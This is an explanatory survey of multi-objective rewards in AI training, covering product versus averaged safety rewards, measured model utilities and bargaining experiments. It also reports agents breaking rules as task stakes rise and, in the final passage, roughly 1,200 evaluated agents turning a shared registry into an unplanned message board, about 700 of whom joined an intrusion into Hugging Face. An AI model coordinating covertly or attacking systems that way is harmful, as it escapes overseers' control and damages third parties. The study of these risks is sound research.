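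Many training objectives also include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and this affects how much the trained model randomises. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give the formula for a choice between two actions. If the reference model picks each action half the time, the trained model picks the one with the higher reward with probability

1/(1 + e^(−γΔ)),

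where Δ is the difference in reward and γ is the strength of optimisation. This is 73% when γΔ = 1 and 95% when γΔ = 3. The model mixes because of the penalty, and not to keep an opponent guessing. The penalised objective is concave in the model's own probabilities, so a finite one-shot game between players who really maximised such objectives would always have an equilibrium.

With a weighted sum, high enough stakes in a task can also outweigh any rule. Brennan and colleagues simulated an agent that weighs the stakes of a task against the stakes of a rule of conduct. In situations where humans never rewarded breaking the rule, the agent's probability of breaking it rose from 1% to 99.9% as the stakes of the task rose from 1 to 6. They add that a single reward need not work this way, because a reward model trained on human judgements can score each situation differently.

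### Rewards that multiply, and limits on averages

In training GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score to get the final reward for each response to a safety-related prompt (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). Two reward models produced the scores, each from 0 to 1. Because the scores are multiplied separately for each response, this resembles ESR with a single response as the outcome.

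The order matters. Suppose a model can answer a risky technical question in three ways, with these illustrative scores:

| Response | Helpfulness, safety | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full technical answer | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0, 1 | 0 |
| General overview | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2 |

Training on the product of each response's scores favours the overview. If OpenAI instead multiplied the average scores, the best policy would be to give the dangerous answer half the time and refuse the other half. Both averages would be 0.5, for a product of 0.25.

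Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT and four responses to each. The model with the new training was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other on openly malicious ones.

Other researchers have used different nonlinear rewards. *LANG* (2026), which trains models to reason in many languages, applies a threshold utility to each response, giving a reward of 1 only if the response is in the right language, follows the required format and has the correct answer. *GTAlign* (2025) uses the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's, which is zero if either is zero.

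Some methods put the limit on an average instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one, Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which maximises expected helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a limit. This resembles SER with a threshold, as in the constrained Markov games where a commuter has to be on time 75% of the time.

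*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of such limits, which it calls safety compensation. Suppose a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5, and anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though one answer is unsafe. The paper's method replaces every negative score with 0 before averaging, which raises the average to 2.5, above the limit. In effect, this switches from scalarised expected returns (SER) to expected scalarised returns (ESR).

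In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer, while training with their method reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Summing objectives also has a practical advantage. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports attempts to combine objectives nonlinearly inside PPO, a common training algorithm that limits the size of each update. These combinations consistently worsened performance because they violated assumptions behind that limit.

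### Whether one number is enough

In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a single reward is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, arguing that a weighted sum limits which compromises an agent can find and that a single reward fixes one weighting in advance. An agent with vector rewards can pursue its current goal while learning about goals it may have later.

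Vamplew and colleagues consider a single reward more dangerous than several. Silver and co-authors imagined an agent that is rewarded for collecting round pebbles and develops tools and persuasive skills to get more of them. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the machine in a thought experiment that pursues paperclips without limit. They would rather have a system prepare policies for many possible utility functions, let people help choose one, and have an overseer review the results and adjust the system.

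Silver and co-authors accept that agents have several objectives, but reply that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They add that an agent with a single reward could develop its own ways of handling several objectives. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports their position better than weighted sums do, because if a player satisfies the axioms, one number per outcome represents its preferences exactly, however nonlinear they are. OpenAI's product is such a number. Brennan and colleagues likewise conclude that, in their model, it makes no difference whether an agent keeps two objectives or one score for each action, as long as it has learned the right trade-off.

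That argument does not cover users who care about averages, because no score for single outcomes can reproduce SER. For these users, a single number per outcome leaves out information the agent needs. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether users judge averages or single outcomes. If they judge single outcomes, the case for vectors is practical, since developers may not know the right trade-off before training and users may disagree about it.

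### Averages for whom

The developer of a popular model sees the totals over a very large number of conversations, so valuing the average outcome is roughly right for the developer. But a user who asks about chest pain has only one conversation, and good answers to other people do not make up for a bad answer to that user.

Rădulescu and colleagues' survey treats utility as belonging to a system's users, who should therefore determine the criterion. But Vamplew and colleagues observed in 2024 that the developer picks the criterion in ordinary reinforcement learning, while a system that learns a set of policies can leave the final choice to the user.

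An analyst has to identify the player before choosing a criterion. If two companies' purchasing agents bargain with each other thousands of times a day, the companies are the players, and scalarised expected returns (SER) is the better guess. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) is the better guess when two people each send an agent to settle a single dispute.

Even a developer who cares only about averages can't count on them being predictable. The earlier calculation for the commuter assumed independent trips, but copies of one model share the same flaws. Suppose each of N conversations yields (0, 2) or (2, 0) with equal probability, and utility is the product of the two averages. If ρ is the correlation between any two conversations, the variance of each average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, and the expected utility is

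1 − ρ − (1 − ρ)/N.

With independent conversations this approaches 1, the SER value. With a correlation of 0.2 it never exceeds 0.8, even after a billion conversations.

Brennan and colleagues study an extreme case in which all copies of an agent face the same uncertainty. In each generation, the environment rewards either completing a task (80% of the time) or following a rule (20%). Copies that chose the rewarded action each produce *k* new copies, and the others produce none. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does so, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards the rule.

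The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule. It then grows by a factor of about 0.61*k* per generation, compared with 0.5*k* for an even split. Each copy succeeds 68% of the time, less than the 80% it would get from always choosing the task.

The copies also have to draw separately. If one draw with the same odds decided for all of them, the whole population would have a 32% chance of disappearing each generation. The optimal split depends on the assumption that copies that take the wrong action leave no descendants, but the example shows that what is best for one copy may be bad for all of them.

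### Users who want different things

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes vector rewards as a tool for this. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) looks for a small portfolio of models that suits users with many different weightings of the objectives. If each user can choose a weighting, an analyst needs to know how preferences vary among users as well as how the model behaves. Another agent interacting with the model may not know which weighting the user chose.

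Developers can also combine users' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) explains how John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem supports adding them up. Social welfare must be the sum of users' utilities if the preferences of every user and of society satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, society's preferences treat users alike, and society is indifferent whenever every user is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also measures welfare by a sum, with a weight for each user.

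Summing users' utilities can seem unfair for the same reason that ESR can seem wrong to someone who wants balance. If an assistant can give a scarce appointment to only one of two users, the sum is the same whether the assistant always favours the first user or tosses a coin. Someone who wants both users to have the same chance would prefer the coin toss, although this preference violates the independence axiom.

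*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) treats the objectives as rival principals who each offer incentives to the same language model, and studies the resulting equilibrium instead of simply adding the objectives. On this approach, a utility function that looks from outside like one player's is the outcome of a game among the objectives.

Developers may also rank instructions. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI specification that sets out which instructions should prevail when they conflict. If a rule of conduct has priority, the model should follow it however valuable the task is. Such a strict priority violates the continuity axiom, so theorems that assume continuous utility do not apply. The earlier example of the courier who must never be fined shows that a game with such a player may have no equilibrium. The model may not follow a written priority,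 so an analyst still has to measure how often it breaks the rule.

### Whether language models hold stable trade-offs

An analyst who knows the reward knows what training encouraged, but the model may have learned something else. Researchers have therefore tried to measure models' preferences directly.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Larger models were more consistent, and in the largest, the chance of a preference cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) was below 1%. The study also tested the formula behind ESR by checking whether a model's value for a lottery equals the average value of its outcomes. The two values were closer in larger models. When models compared different amounts of the same good, their utilities often fitted a logarithmic curve well, with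 each extra unit adding less utility.

These results fit ESR with diminishing returns. But the lotteries did not offer outcomes that combined several objectives, and the questions were about single draws. A model that valued averages over many plays could give the same answers.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. In gambles for money, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B valued gains almost exactly in proportion to their size. That is linear utility, so the gambles cannot show which criterion the model follows. Its choices also depended on the prompt, and it never gambled when prompted to express mild fear.

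In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that models' values are as coherent as *Utility Engineering* suggests. They took 100 outcomes from that paper and made seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Sixteen model configurations compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

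On average, only 59.5% of the resulting curves never fell. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with reasoning and 41.3% without, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3% and 54.1%, so the larger model was not more coherent. Models rarely misunderstood the versions, since they picked the better one about 97% of the time when comparing two directly.

The test is strict, since a single dip in seven steps counts as a failure. The curves mostly rose, so the results from Ajayi and colleagues give no reason to think that models choose at random. But some equilibria under ESR, such as the one in the (Im)balancing act game, depend on exact utilities. These measurements are too rough to predict behavior in such games, although they might be good enough in a game where one action is clearly better.

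A consistent ranking may also have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and the utilities predicted 94% of new choices correctly. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

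Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry produced for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is about the rate expected by chance. When Zhou and Ackerman told the models to try hard, judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time. The fitted utilities might therefore be poor predictors of how hard the models would try to win a game that rewarded players with these outcomes.

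Models' priorities also change with the setting. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a general questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts. For a typical value, about eight of the ten models shifted in the same direction. An analyst might correct for such a regular shift, but would need data from situations similar to the game.

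*Are We Aligned?* (2025) found that models consistently put safety above autonomy and transparency, but when fairness conflicted with privacy, Gemini Flash models and phi-4 expressed no clear preference in more than half of their answers. If these answers reflect a real gap in the models' preferences rather than caution about answering, Pareto–Nash equilibrium may describe these models better than ESR or SER.

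Some evidence suggests a common structure inside models. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) give each value a position in a model's internal activity and use the difference between two positions to predict which value will prevail when the two conflict. In five models, the predictions had average scores of 0.69 to 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), including for pairs of values on which the method had no labelled examples.

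Later training can change a trade-off a model has already learned. Brennan and colleagues taught small neural networks to follow a rule of conduct, then trained them in an environment that rewarded only the task. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 exposures to each situation. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 exposures. It is not known whether large language models behave the same way, but a forecast based on tests of one model version may not apply to the next.

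### Games with more than one objective

No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether language models play an equilibrium under ESR or SER when given a table of vector payoffs and nonlinear utility functions. The nearest evidence comes from bargaining.

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks, such as renting a flat. The agents negotiated price and other terms, such as the length of a lease, without knowing how much the other side valued each term. They were scored out of 100, with higher scores for deals that had a high total value, split that value evenly and were reached quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.3, GPT-5.4 scored 35.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.8.

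The models nearly always reached a deal, but the deals captured only 57% to 67% of the possible joint gain on average. At most 8.9% of any model's deals were both close to efficient and reasonably fair. Claude's deals were efficient more often than any other model's, at 21.2%, but many were lopsided.

The low scores show that the models often missed trades in which each side gives up what it values less. They don't show which criterion the models follow, because the agents' instructions gave each term a value and had these values added together. Liu and colleagues used concave utilities only to rescore finished deals. The low scores also don't show that the models were out of equilibrium, since an equilibrium can be inefficient.

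Other experiments set a moral norm against a payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) places models in repeated games where the ethical action lowers their payoff, and varies the moral context, the opponent's behaviour and the threat to the agent's survival. The norm is loosely a second objective, but it has no numerical value, so an analyst would have to estimate its weight from the models' choices.

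That estimate might not hold even for the same game in another language. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models often reversed their behaviour between English and Vietnamese, although the payoffs were the same. Models that received lower penalties in one language tended to receive higher ones in the other.

### Single draws and shared signals

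A language model usually samples its words at random, so two copies with the same instructions may act differently. An operator who wants a single random choice to stay fixed can make it in advance and write the result into every copy's instructions. None of the experiments above tests whether a model would stick to that choice if it had a reason to switch.

How a model is trained may affect whether it randomizes among actions at all. When Brennan and colleagues trained small networks to repeat rewarded actions, the networks learned to choose the more frequently rewarded action almost every time. A network that instead learned to predict which action the environment would reward, using its whole history, came close to matching the actual reward frequencies. The first kind of network would poorly fit any equilibrium that requires a particular mixture, such as the one in matching pennies.

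The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Shared signals that prevent miscoordination can also make it easier for agents to collude against other people's interests.

Agents may also communicate through a channel that nobody meant to give them. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents each worked on a cybersecurity task in a separate computing environment. The agents discovered that they could all reach the same internal software registry and used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A forecast that treated the agents as independent players would have been wrong once they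 found the registry.
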